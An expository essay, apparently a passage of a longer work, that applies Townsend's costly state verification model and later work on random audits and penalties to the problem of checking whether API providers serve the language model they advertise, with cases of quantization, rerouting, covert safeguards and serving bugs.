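# Costly state verification as a model for auditing whether API providers serve the model they advertise

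## What a buyer of model access pays for and cannot see

Costly state verification, which Robert Townsend introduced in 1979, is an economic theory of contracts in which one party knows a fact and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. For example, a lender may have to hire an accountant to see a borrower's profits. More recently, people who buy answers from a large language model over the internet have faced the same problem. The buyer asks for a particular model, pays that model's price and receives text. Because usually only the seller knows which model wrote the text, the seller has an opportunity to use a cheaper one.

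How often a buyer should check and how much a seller who cheats should pay both depend on what the seller promised, which is harder to determine than it sounds.

### How providers sell access

The provider runs the model and sells access to it through an API (application programming interface). The buyer's software sends the provider's servers a request containing a model name and a prompt, and the servers send back a reply. The bill depends on the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, for instance, lists claude-fable-5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Replies commonly include a field naming the model that answered, but the provider's own software fills it in, so the buyer learns only what the provider reports.

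A model's name refers to its weights, the billions of numbers, fixed by training, that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next token. Anyone can download a model with open weights, such as Meta's Llama, so many firms sell access to the same one. An auditor (whoever checks which model the provider served) can also run a private copy as a reference model for comparison. Outsiders have no copy of a model with closed weights, such as Claude or GPT, which makes auditing much harder.

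The model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. The serving software converts the scores to probabilities proportional to exp(ℓ/T) and draws a token at random. T is the sampling temperature. Answers to the same prompt are nearly identical when T is low and vary more as it rises. Even an honest provider therefore returns different answers to the same prompt, so a single odd answer proves very little. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, which would give an auditor much more information than the text alone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed eleven providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, Together.ai for one token, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock for none.

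### What a provider saves

Weights take up memory on expensive chips, and the chips must read them to produce each token. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, compared with 140 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight version. A provider can also keep the large model but quantize it, which means storing each weight less precisely, in one byte or half a byte. This halves or quarters the memory and often speeds up the model, usually with a small loss of quality.

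List prices give a rough idea of how much running costs differ between models. When OpenAI sold its GPT-6 family in three sizes, the largest (Astra) cost $50 per million output tokens and the smallest (Luna) $0.50. Prices include profit, so the gap in running costs may be quite different, and buyers would soon notice if they got the smallest model instead of the largest. Swapping models of similar quality is more tempting because it is harder to notice. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) compares two Claude models from a public benchmark of AI agents. Opus 4.1 cost about 3.4 times as much to run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and succeeded on 61% of tasks against 50%. A provider who quietly served Sonnet in place of Opus would save about 70% of the running cost. The buyer would see eleven more failures per hundred tasks, a difference that is easy to put down to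 bad luck over a few dozen tasks.

### Principal and agent

In economists' terms, the buyer is the principal, who pays for a job, and the provider is the agent, who does it. The agent can have two kinds of advantage. Under hidden information, the agent knows a fact the principal does not, such as a firm's true profits. Under hidden action, also called moral hazard, the agent does something the principal cannot watch, such as working carelessly. Velasevic and colleagues treat the choice of model as a hidden action and propose paying the provider according to the measured quality of the answers.

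Substitution can be treated as hidden action or hidden information, depending on the stage. While the provider is deciding where to send a request, its decision is a hidden action. Once the answer exists, only the provider knows which model wrote it, and the provider reports on this either in the model field or simply by sending the bill. Costly state verification starts at this second stage, where the "state" is the hidden fact and the principal can pay to check the report.

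A buyer who pays for quality is paying for a noisy signal of which model was served, since a strong model sometimes fails and a weak one often succeeds. The buyer can instead pay to check whether the provider's report was true. Costly state verification fits this case imperfectly, because the profits a borrower reports depend partly on luck, whereas a provider chooses which model to serve and then reports that choice.

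### What counts as the advertised model

Cai and colleagues offer a strict definition. Write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the same probability under whatever really sits behind the API. The provider is honest if

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

for every prompt x that the buyer might send. Any difference counts as substitution, whether or not the provider intended it. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a model from another family or a fine-tuned variant (one that someone has trained further).

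This gives a statistician something definite to test, but it seems too strict as a commercial promise because many innocent choices move the probabilities a little. Substitution could instead be defined as serving a model other than the advertised one without saying so, which is closer to what buyers mean. This leaves open what makes a model "other" and what counts as "saying so", and the hard cases mostly depend on one of those questions.

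Each case can be tested against a minimal contract, in which the buyer pays a price per token for answers from a named model and the parties agree on nothing else. In practice, the contract's wording matters a good deal. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), cites legal experts who note that the law usually treats hosted models as a service. This makes the warranties that protect buyers of goods hard to apply, so buyers have to rely on the contract for protection.

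### Same model, different answers

Researchers disagree about whether a copy of a model at lower numerical precision counts as a substitute. Cai and colleagues count an 8-bit copy as one. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) classed real endpoints, each of which is one provider's hosted version of a model. It grouped endpoints advertising 8-bit weights with the plainly honest ones, along with those advertising 16-bit weights or stating no precision, and put only those with 4-bit weights in a separate group of special cases. Some buyers get lower precision without asking for it. 商傳媒 reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, allows quantized (lower-precision) versions unless the user switches them off.

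A provider that serves an 8-bit copy probably does not breach a contract that only names the model, since a model's name does not normally specify a precision. A 4-bit copy is less clearly allowed, but to show a breach the buyer would have to rely on trade custom, which does not seem settled. A buyer who cares about precision should specify it in the contract.

A system prompt is text that the provider or an application developer places ahead of the user's input. It can make a model perform worse without changing the weights. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic changed the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to instruct the model to keep its messages short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. In March, it had also lowered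 the tool's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. It told users about that change in the product and reversed it after they complained.

Neither change breaches a contract that names only the model, because the named model answered every time. Anthropic reported that the API was unaffected, so these were changes to a product built on the model. But a provider could quietly make similar changes to an API, and a buyer whose contract names only the model would have no remedy there either. A provider can evidently spend less on an answer, or return a worse one, without changing the weights.

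### Different weights under one name

Providers sometimes change which model version a name refers to. Anthropic used to offer aliases, short names that pointed to the newest dated snapshot of a model, and typically updated them within a week of a new release. It recommended the dated names for production use. Starting with the 4.6 generation, each short name refers to a single fixed snapshot, according to Anthropic, which also states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. Redirecting a name to a newer snapshot fulfills the contract if the documentation defines the name as a pointer to the latest version, but would breach it if the provider had described the name as fixed.

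DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a less clear-cut case. In September 2026 it retired a model called V4-Flash and announced that requests under the old name would temporarily go to the newer V4.1-Flash. Read literally, a contract for V4-Flash forbids this, because the buyer gets another model, but it is not substitution, because DeepSeek announced it publicly. The change is a breach even if the new model is better, since a researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment needs the old weights. DeepSeek also announced that it would send requests for the larger V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash and bill them at the lower V4.1-Flash rate. This would have breached a contract for V4-Pro in the same way, but a provider that passes on the lower price has much less reason to cheat. DeepSeek dropped the V4-Pro plan before it took effect (Yotta Labs, 2026).

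Products that openly choose between models are a simpler case. Cursor, which makes programming tools, sells a router that sends each query to whichever model suits its context, complexity and subject. 商傳媒 relays a claim that early testers cut their costs by 30 to 50%. Buyers pay for the router to choose the model, and the contract names no particular one, so serving one model rather than another doesn't breach it.

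Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends overflow requests to a less busy variant when the requested model is under heavy load. The motive may be harmless, and the buyer might even prefer a fast answer from a similar model to a slow one from the requested model. But this is still both a breach and a substitution, because the contract names one model and the provider served another without telling the buyer. Anthropic denies doing anything like this, writing in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

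Providers commonly and deliberately reroute requests for safety, but the switch may not be obvious to the buyer. In early 2026, OpenAI began sending requests that its classifiers found suspicious from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with strong hacking skills, to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the policy, acknowledges that the classifiers sometimes flag legitimate work, and notes that the request logs include the name of the answering model. OpenAI added notices inside the product later, and not everywhere at once. In a February forum thread, *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user reports that the model had become slower and felt different, so they turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 in the record.

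Each rerouted request breaches a contract that names only GPT-5.3-Codex. It would also be substitution if the provider had not told the customer, but a public policy page and a log entry just barely count as telling them. This user found out about the rerouting only after suspecting something.

Anthropic handles Claude Fable 5 more openly. In its apps, Anthropic sends a blocked request to an Opus model, notifies the user, and labels the answer with the model that gave it. On the API, the buyer gets a refusal, and the request goes to another model only if the buyer has set that up. Anthropic does not charge for an API request that Fable 5 refuses before producing any output. For such a request, the barest contract is at worst unfulfilled, and the buyer knows it.

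### Answers made worse on purpose, and by accident

Fable 5 is also the hardest case for any definition based on weights. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, one safeguard secretly worsened its answers to requests about building frontier AI systems, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording of the system card, the safety document released with the model. According to that wording, Anthropic would not switch these requests to a different model, but would limit Fable 5 through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction) or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights.

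Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page document. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that an ordinary fallback to an Opus model replaced it.

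If the secret version used a modified prompt or a steering vector, it probably would not have breached a contract that promised only "Claude Fable 5", since the named weights still produced the answer. Fine-tuning arguably would have breached it, because Cai and colleagues list fine-tuned variants among the substitutes. It seems odd for this to depend on the method, when the buyer pays full price for a deliberately weakened answer in every case. The same weights can also be offered under different names. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, share weights but have different safeguards, and a buyer who had paid for Mythos 5 and received Fable 5 would have good reason to complain.

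It is also unclear whether a paragraph published online counts as disclosure. 商傳媒 reports the view that US rules against deceptive practices may apply to a provider that buries the disclosure deep in its documents and sets defaults that work against the user.

Accidents can produce the same symptoms. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's detailed postmortem.

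- From August 5, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go astray. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who had landed on the wrong server tended to stay there.
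- On August 25, a faulty setting on one type of chip began giving high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- A further change on the same day exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did so could depend on what operations had run just before, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

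The corrupted characters and the compiler fault do not breach a contract that names only the model, because the right model was running, although it ran badly. The misrouting is less clear, because the affected requests reached servers with a different configuration, and such a contract does not settle whether that amounts to a different model. By the strict definition of Cai and colleagues, all three count as substitution, since the probabilities changed and intent is irrelevant. A buyer could reasonably want compensation for all three, but would need a promise about quality to claim it.

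The episode also conflicts with an assumption of costly state verification, that the provider knows the true quality of what it serves. In August 2025, Anthropic did not know that quality had dropped when users began reporting problems early in the month. Its own evaluations had failed to detect what users were describing, and it opened an investigation only toward the end of the month. A provider in that position sends a false report without intending to deceive.

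### Deliberate substitution and honest variation

Suppose the buyer and the provider agree on a set C of acceptable ways to run the advertised model M. The set might allow a range of temperatures, weights of 8 bits or more and a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* defines a provider as honest, roughly, if some configuration in C, applied to M, generates the answers the buyer receives. The auditor does not need to know which configuration. Differences between configurations inside C are honest variation. A provider commits deliberate substitution when it chooses to answer some share of requests, the substitution rate, with a model outside C while billing for M and not telling the buyer.

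Defining C too narrowly leads to accusations against honest firms, while defining it too widely lets providers serve cheap variants undetected, with 4-bit weights the obvious candidate. Providers rarely document these settings, and some are surprising. TokenRhythm found that one model developer's own endpoint applied a strong presence penalty, which discourages a model from reusing tokens. Its audit clears that developer only because C included such penalties.

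An auditor cannot infer intent even from a well-drawn C. An auditor who sampled Sonnet 4 during the worst hour of August 31, 2025 would have received about one answer in six from the wrong kind of server. A provider that cheated by substituting another model on 16% of requests could produce much the same results. The answers would not show that the cheating provider knew the rate and profited from it, or that Anthropic needed weeks to find its fault. A buyer who wants to punish cheating and forgive accidents needs to see the provider's internal records, because without them the contract has to treat both the same way.

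## Townsend's model of costly state verification

Inspecting a provider's internal records could often show a buyer whether the provider cheated. Inspection costs money, so the buyer would have to decide when to pay for it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) works out what contracts look like when one party can learn the other's secret only at a cost.

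Townsend wanted to explain a puzzle about ordinary finance, not fraud. According to the standard theory of markets under uncertainty, which Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu developed, people should sign contracts whose payments vary with whatever happens. Few real contracts do this. A bond pays the same whether the firm has a decent year or a spectacular one, unless the firm goes bankrupt. Many insurance policies do not cover small losses.

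Arrow had suggested part of the reason, which is that a contract can depend on an event only if the parties can tell whether it happened. The economist Roy Radner made this a formal rule by allowing only contracts that depend on events both parties can see. Townsend relaxed the rule by letting the parties pay to make a hidden event visible, and the contract specifies when they will.

### Two agents and one hidden income

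The two agents are easiest to think of as a borrower and a lender, although Townsend also reads them as a policyholder and an insurer. The borrower's income, y, is random and lies between α and β. Both agents know how likely each income is, but only the borrower sees the one that occurs. The lender's income is fixed. The borrower is risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure income to a gamble with the same average, so both agents can gain from a contract under which the borrower pays more when y is high and less when it is low.

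Verification reveals y to the lender without error. The cost comes out of the borrower's income, and nobody in the model receives it. Townsend suggests that a firm might need to hire independent auditors, but notes that the model contains no such third party. Having the borrower pay matters less than it seems to, because the borrower and lender can adjust the other terms of the contract to pass the cost to the lender.

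Before the income is known, the agents agree on a transfer rule g and a set S of incomes. The borrower hands over g(y) when income is y, and verification takes place if y is in S.

1. The borrower sees y and announces whether there is to be verification.
2. If there is, the borrower bears the cost, the lender learns y, and the borrower pays g(y).
3. If there is not, the borrower may pay any amount that the contract specifies for some income outside S.

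The borrower requests verification here, much as a firm files for bankruptcy or a policyholder files a claim, whereas in a tax audit the uninformed side decides whom to check. Most of Townsend's results follow from step 3. Without verification, the lender cannot tell incomes outside S apart, so it cannot object when the borrower picks the smallest payment on the list.

### Why the unverified payment is constant

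Townsend calls a contract consistent if the borrower, acting purely out of self-interest, asks for verification exactly when the contract requires it and pays exactly what the contract specifies. This is close to what economists now call an incentive-compatible contract, one under which honesty pays the informed party at least as well as cheating. Write R for a fixed payment and k for the cost of verification, which may vary with the amount at stake. Townsend's Lemma 2.1 is that a contract is consistent if and only if

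g(y) = R for every income outside S, and

g(y) + k < R for every income in S.

To see why the unverified payment has to be constant, suppose the contract asks for 60 when income is 100 and 40 when income is 80, with no verification at either. The lender will never receive 60, because a borrower with 100 will pay 40 and the lender cannot tell that income was not 80.

The second condition gives the borrower a reason to ask for verification. Suppose the fixed payment is 60, verification costs the borrower 5, and the contract requires verification at an income of 80. If the payment after verification is 57, the borrower would pay 62 in total, and so will pay the fixed 60 without asking for verification. The borrower asks only if the payment after verification is below 55. At exactly 55 the borrower is indifferent, and Townsend assumes that an indifferent borrower does not ask. Together, the conditions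 are also sufficient, because a borrower inside S saves money by asking, while a borrower outside S gains nothing by asking, since the lowest payment available without verification is R.

Lemma 2.2 shows that restricting attention to consistent contracts loses nothing. Both agents know the rules and can work out what the borrower will do under any contract, so an inconsistent contract is equivalent to a consistent one that specifies what the borrower will actually do. For example, the contract requiring 60 or 40 is equivalent to one requiring a flat 40.

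The same logic applies to a provider, with the direction of payment reversed. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay more for answers from a large model than for answers from a small one, but never checks which model it got. The provider will always report the large model, so the buyer will always pay the higher price.

### Why verification happens at low incomes

Many contracts are consistent, and Townsend looks for those that give the borrower the highest expected utility while guaranteeing the lender at least a given level. The main result is that verification should happen only when income falls below a threshold y*. Townsend proves this twice, under different assumptions about the cost of verification.

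For Proposition 3.1, the cost depends on how much relief the borrower gets. Let I = R − g(y) be the discount from the fixed payment, and let Ψ(I) be the cost of verifying a claim to that discount. Townsend assumes that Ψ is smooth, that it rises at least proportionally as the discount grows, that Ψ(0) = 0, and that the first unit of discount costs less than one unit to verify. (Otherwise nobody would bother with insurance.) The agents should then grant some discount at income y whenever

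[1 − Ψ′(0)] · U₂′(y − R) > λ · U₁′(y₁ + R).

The left side is the value to the borrower of the first unit of discount, net of verification, where U₂′ is the borrower's marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption. The right side is the lender's loss from giving up that unit, where y₁ is the lender's income and λ is a weight that depends on how much the contract must leave the lender. The left side falls as y rises, because an extra unit matters less to a richer borrower. The right side does not depend on y, so the two sides cross at most once, and verification is worthwhile only below the crossing point.

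Townsend gives an example with a risk-neutral lender, who cares only about average income. The borrower's possible incomes are all equally likely, and verification costs a fraction a of the discount. When a is 0, the lender insures the borrower completely and verifies every income. As a approaches 1, both insurance and verification disappear. Every threshold in between is optimal for some value of a. A borrower whose income y is below the threshold y* gets a discount of (y* − y)/(1 − a), which leaves him, after the verification cost, with as much as a borrower at the threshold. The formula holds except at incomes so low that the lender doesn't have enough money to give the full discount.

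A fixed cost seems more natural, since an accountant's fee need not grow with the sum in dispute. Proposition 3.2 gives the same threshold for this case, but it also assumes a risk-neutral lender, an income that can take any value in its range, and a technical limit on what the borrower consumes.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best contract verified incomes between 40 and 60 but not those between 20 and 40. Moving the verified set to the bottom of the income range, while keeping its total probability the same, leaves the expected cost of verification unchanged. Townsend then adjusts the payments to keep the borrower's average consumption the same, so the lender also gets the same on average. But the borrower now gets lower payments in the worst states rather than the middling ones, which makes consumption less spread out. A risk-averse borrower strictly prefers this, so the original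 contract was not the best.

Townsend interprets the contract as either a bond or an insurance policy. If it is a bond, the firm pays R unless its income y is below y*, in which case it defaults and is audited at a cost. If it is an insurance policy, R is the premium and β − y is the policyholder's loss. The policyholder claims only if the loss exceeds the deductible, β − y*.

The result also depends on when the agents decide to verify. If they had to pay for verification before the income was realized, as in an earlier model by Richard Kihlstrom and Mark Pauly, they would choose either full insurance or none. That could explain why some contracts do not exist, but not why existing ones have deductibles.

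Townsend extended the threshold result to many agents, each with a hidden income, but only under restrictions imposed mainly to make the mathematics tractable. For instance, a payment between two agents can depend only on those two agents' incomes. Townsend found these restrictions unpleasant and hoped readers would too. He also acknowledged that the model might help explain closely held firms, but not why large companies issue both debt and publicly traded shares.

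### The standard debt contract

Townsend's bond differs slightly from ordinary debt in what the borrower keeps after defaulting. When a firm defaults on ordinary debt, the lender takes everything the firm has. Under Proposition 3.2, a defaulting borrower keeps the same positive amount at every verified income, because the contract still insures them.

Gale and Hellwig (1985) closed this gap in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* by proving that, in a simple model of borrowing with hidden returns, the best incentive-compatible contract is the standard debt contract. Attar and Campioni set out the model in detail in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*. An entrepreneur with too little money for a project borrows the rest in a competitive market, and both the entrepreneur and the lender are risk-neutral. Under a standard debt contract, the entrepreneur owes a fixed amount R. The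 lender audits exactly when the project returns less than R, and then keeps the entire return after audit costs.

The fixed repayment R follows from Townsend's lemma. The lender audits only borrowers with less than R, since they cannot pay it and auditing anyone else wastes money. The lender takes everything in bankruptcy because each unit it recovers from failed projects reduces what successful ones have to pay. A lower R means fewer bankruptcies, and so fewer audits.

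For example, suppose the return is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an audit costs the lender 5, and the lender must receive 30 on average after audit costs. If the lender takes everything in bankruptcy, R = 40 is enough, and the lender audits 40% of the time at an expected cost of 2. If the lender takes only half the return in bankruptcy, R has to rise to 60, and the lender audits 60% of the time at an expected cost of 3. The lender still receives 30 on average, so the borrower bears the extra audit cost, and the gentler bankruptcy terms reduce what the borrower expects to keep from 18 to 17.

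This argument only works if the borrower is risk-neutral. According to Attar and Campioni, a risk-averse borrower in Gale and Hellwig's model keeps a constant positive amount in bankruptcy, as in Townsend's. They regard Gale and Hellwig's 1985 paper as essentially a reformulation of Townsend's 1979 paper. That seems a little unfair, because Gale and Hellwig also let the size of the investment vary. They found that the firm never invests more than it would if the lender could see returns at no cost, and invests strictly less whenever a costly bankruptcy could occur.

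### Verifying at random

So far, each report has led either to certain verification or to none. This works tolerably well for loans, because most borrowers repay and only those who default need an audit. It would work badly for hosted models. The report that needs verifying is the one that benefits the informed party, and for a provider that is the claim to have served the advertised model. An honest provider makes this claim with every bill, so certain verification would mean checking every request, which could easily cost more than the answers are worth.

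Section 4 of Townsend's paper introduces an alternative in which the borrower reports an income and a random draw decides whether it is verified. The contract sets the probability of verification for each possible report and the payment for each outcome, including what the borrower must pay if verification reveals a lie.

Townsend considers only two possible incomes and shows that random verification can improve on the best contract with certain verification, in which a low report always triggers verification and a high report never does. Suppose that a borrower who had the high income but reported the low one loses everything when verified. Under certain verification, lying leaves the borrower with nothing, while telling the truth leaves something, so the contract can lower the probability of verification slightly without making it worthwhile to lie. Payments to the lender stay the same,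 and the borrower is better off because an honest low-income borrower, who bears the cost of verification in Townsend's model, now bears it less often.

A numerical example shows how large the saving can be. For simplicity, the borrower is risk-neutral and the lender pays for audits. The borrower's income is either 20 or 100. The borrower owes 20 after reporting the low income and 60 after reporting the high one, and loses all of the income if an audit reveals a lie.

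A borrower with 100 who tells the truth keeps 40. One who reports 20 keeps 80 if there is no audit and nothing if there is. If p is the audit rate for low reports, honesty pays at least as well as lying when

(1 − p) × 80 ≤ 40,

so p must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the borrower is indifferent, and any slightly higher rate makes honesty strictly better. Auditing half of the low reports therefore deters lying as effectively as auditing all of them, and the expected audit cost falls by half.

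Boyd and Smith (1993), in *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts?*, derive the general version for the lowest income in a model of this kind. If the two lowest incomes are x₁ and x₂, and the borrower pays x₁ at the lower one and R on average at the higher one, then the required audit rate is

p = (R − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁).

The numerator is the amount a borrower saves by underreporting, and the denominator is the amount a lying borrower loses if audited. The audit rate has to rise with the amount the borrower owes. If the contract required a borrower with 100 to pay 90, the lender would have to audit 87.5% of low reports. If it required all 100, an honest borrower would keep nothing, so the lender would have to audit every low report to deter lying, and randomizing would save nothing.

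Suppose low incomes occur half the time and an audit costs 4. Auditing every report of low income then costs the lender 2 per loan on average, while auditing a random half of them costs 1. If competition forces the lender to pass the saving on to the borrower, the high payment can fall from 60 to about 57.9. The lower payment weakens the borrower's temptation to lie, so the audit rate can also fall, from 50% to about 47%.

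The lowest audit rate that deters lying depends heavily on how much a liar can lose. In the example, an audited liar loses only 80, so the rate cannot go below one half. Townsend points out that a risk-averse borrower may regard near-starvation as almost unboundedly bad, in which case the threat of it would deter lying even with a tiny probability of verification. There is then no best contract, because a harsher penalty could always make any positive probability smaller, but a probability of zero would deter nobody.

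### What Townsend proved about random audits, and what came later

Townsend's propositions about debt and deductibles all concern deterministic verification, although later writers often cite the 1979 paper for the whole theory of auditing, including random audits. Random verification appears in one example with two incomes, which shows that deterministic verification is not generally optimal. Townsend calls this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme" in the introduction, and in the conclusion describes the restriction to deterministic verification as perhaps the most troublesome in the paper.

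Townsend wrote that "little has been determined" about what the best random scheme looks like in general. He conjectured that the probability of verification should never rise with reported income, and might be zero for high reports. Border and Sobel (1987) later developed the general theory for risk-neutral agents in *Samurai Accountant*, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) developed it for risk-averse ones.

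Townsend returned to the problem in *Information constrained insurance* (1988), where he computed optimal audit rates rather than deriving them from theorems. In one example, two people have 5 units each, and one of them privately learns how badly he needs to consume. There are four equally likely levels of need, and an audit costs half a unit. The best contract audits 48% of claims to the greatest need, 37% of those to the next level, and under 1% of the rest. When an audit costs 2 units, the two higher rates fall to 41% and 21%, and at 5 units there are no audits. When an audit costs half a unit, hidden information is as harmful as destroying 1.2% of the pair's endowment. This rises to 2.6% if claims to each level must be audited either always or never.

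Boyd and Smith reached a very different estimate for corporate lending. They fitted a model with risk-neutral agents to US data and compared the best contracts with and without random audits. Banning random audits cost about 0.003% to 0.03% of a firm's assets at the start of the loan. A loss this small could explain why real loan contracts almost never include random audits, since even modest costs of writing and enforcing such a clause would outweigh the benefit. *Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019) gives another reason. If audits are unreliable, borrowers and lenders may dispute the results, and the prospect of disputes favors contracts with limited penalties and no random monitoring.

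Boyd and Smith's figure is probably a poor guide to how much randomizing audits would save for hosted models. Randomizing can save at most what the parties would otherwise spend on audits, and a lender who audits only defaulters may not spend much. A buyer who would otherwise have to check every request could save far more.

Unlike verification with certainty, random verification requires a draw that both sides trust. Townsend assumes "some machine (urn)" that both agents know to produce verification with the agreed probabilities. The lender cannot secretly skip an audit to save money, and the borrower cannot learn the outcome before reporting. Townsend points to rough equivalents in practice, such as the partly random timing of government bank audits, companies' checks on their own divisions and, reportedly, tax audits. In all of these, an inspector has discretion over whom to check, whereas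 Townsend's model has only the borrower, the lender and the urn.

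## Random audits when penalties are limited

In the two-income example of random verification, a caught liar lost 80, so the lender had to audit half the low reports. If the liar could lose 8,000, auditing one low report in 200 would be enough. This suggests that if nothing limits the penalty, a principal could keep raising it and deter almost any cheating at almost no cost.

### Rare audits and huge fines

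Economists associate this argument with Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper on how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. Let p be the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms and O the number of offenses. Becker looks for the p and f that minimize the social loss

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O.

D is the net harm from offenses, and C is the cost of police and courts. The last term is the loss to society from punishment. For fines, b is about zero, because someone else receives what the offender pays. For prison, b is above one, because society also pays for guards and buildings.

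Risk-neutral offenders care only about the expected punishment, pf. Halving the probability of punishment, p, and doubling the punishment, f, therefore leaves the number of offenses, the harm and the cost of punishment unchanged, but reduces the enforcement cost, C. Repeating this step keeps reducing the loss as p approaches zero. Suppose that evading a tax saves $1,000 and an audit costs $200. With a fine of $2,000, the tax office has to audit half of all taxpayers to deter evasion, which costs $100 per taxpayer. With a fine of $2 million, it can audit one in 2,000, which costs 10 cents per taxpayer. The argument is even stronger for risk-averse offenders, who fear a rare, large fine more than a frequent, small one with the same average.

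Becker did not think that real criminals fit this description. Studies of seven felonies had found that offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which in Becker's model means that offenders like risk. A small chance of a severe punishment deters such people less than a larger chance of a moderate one, so the best p stays above zero. Becker also noted that juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very severe. Raising f could then make convictions so hard to get that total enforcement costs rise, even at a lower p.

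Companies deciding whether to cheat on a contract are probably less risk-seeking than burglars, so for API providers a cap on penalties matters more than an appetite for risk. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) includes such a cap in a model of institutions, such as lenders, that check some of the claims applicants make. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught cheating, so without a cap the institution could keep raising the penalty and reduce its audits toward zero. Even with a cap, there is a reason to set penalties below it, because audits sometimes accuse honest applicants. A firm that does not bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts it prefers lighter penalties and more checks.

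### Where Townsend meets the same limit

In Townsend's model, the threat of near-starvation takes the place of an unlimited fine. Suppose that a borrower with logarithmic utility keeps 40 by telling the truth and 80 by lying and escaping an audit. If a caught liar is left with c, an audit rate of p deters lying when

ln 40 ≥ (1 − p) ln 80 + p ln c.

Auditing one report in n is then enough if the contract leaves a caught liar with c = 80/2^n. This amount is 20 for auditing one report in 2, about 0.08 for one in 10, and less than 0.0001 for one in 20.

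The two agents can get as close as they like to the outcome they would have if verification were free by lowering c and p together. They never reach it, so this version of Townsend's problem has no best contract.

### Brigands and villagers

Border and Sobel avoided the problem by assuming that the agent is risk-neutral and cannot pay more than their wealth. The title of their paper alludes to Kurosawa's film *Seven Samurai*, in which brigands demand tribute from a village, but the model also describes a tax office or a manager collecting profits from a division. The principal wants the agent's money and offers nothing in return. Only the agent knows how much money they have, but an audit would reveal the amount without error.

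Wealth takes one of the values x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. For each value xᵢ that the agent might report, the principal announces three numbers in advance:

- the tax tᵢ, which the agent pays if there is no audit;
- the audit rate pᵢ;
- the post-audit payment fᵢ, which replaces the tax if an audit confirms the report.

The principal also threatens to take everything from a caught liar. This costs the principal nothing, because under the best schemes nobody lies. An honest agent with wealth xᵢ pays on average

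rᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)tᵢ + pᵢfᵢ,

and has no reason to report xⱼ instead if

xᵢ − rᵢ ≥ (1 − pⱼ)(xᵢ − tⱼ).

The left side is what an honest agent keeps on average. The right side is the same average for a liar, who keeps xᵢ − tⱼ if there is no audit and nothing if there is. The condition applies only to reports whose tax the agent can afford, so a poor agent cannot pose as a much richer one.

Brigands may want the most revenue after audit costs, while a tax office may want to raise a fixed sum with as few audits as possible. To cover both goals, Border and Sobel study audit-efficient schemes, in which the principal cannot lower one audit rate without raising another or losing expected revenue. In every such scheme with any auditing, taxes rise with reported wealth while audit rates fall to zero. Richer agents pay more on average but generally also keep more. The poorest agents lose everything they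 have, which Border and Sobel call an unpleasant consequence. These results hold regardless of how common each level of wealth is.

Audit rates fall as reported income rises because agents who lie understate their income. A low report brings a low tax, so the principal must audit low reports often to deter richer agents from making them. The principal never audits the highest report, since nobody gains by making it falsely. Similarly, a buyer has no reason to check a provider's admission that it served the cheaper model.

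A tax office can audit low reports without targeting poor people. It can sort taxpayers by occupation or neighborhood and then audit those who report unusually little income for their group.

Random audits matter much less when the principal demands the same sum from everyone and takes everything from those who cannot pay, as in a standard debt contract. An efficient principal then uses random audits for at most one level of reported wealth, the highest level below that sum. The principal always audits lower reports and never audits higher ones. Random audits are more widely useful when payments vary with wealth.

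### Why an honest person gets a rebate

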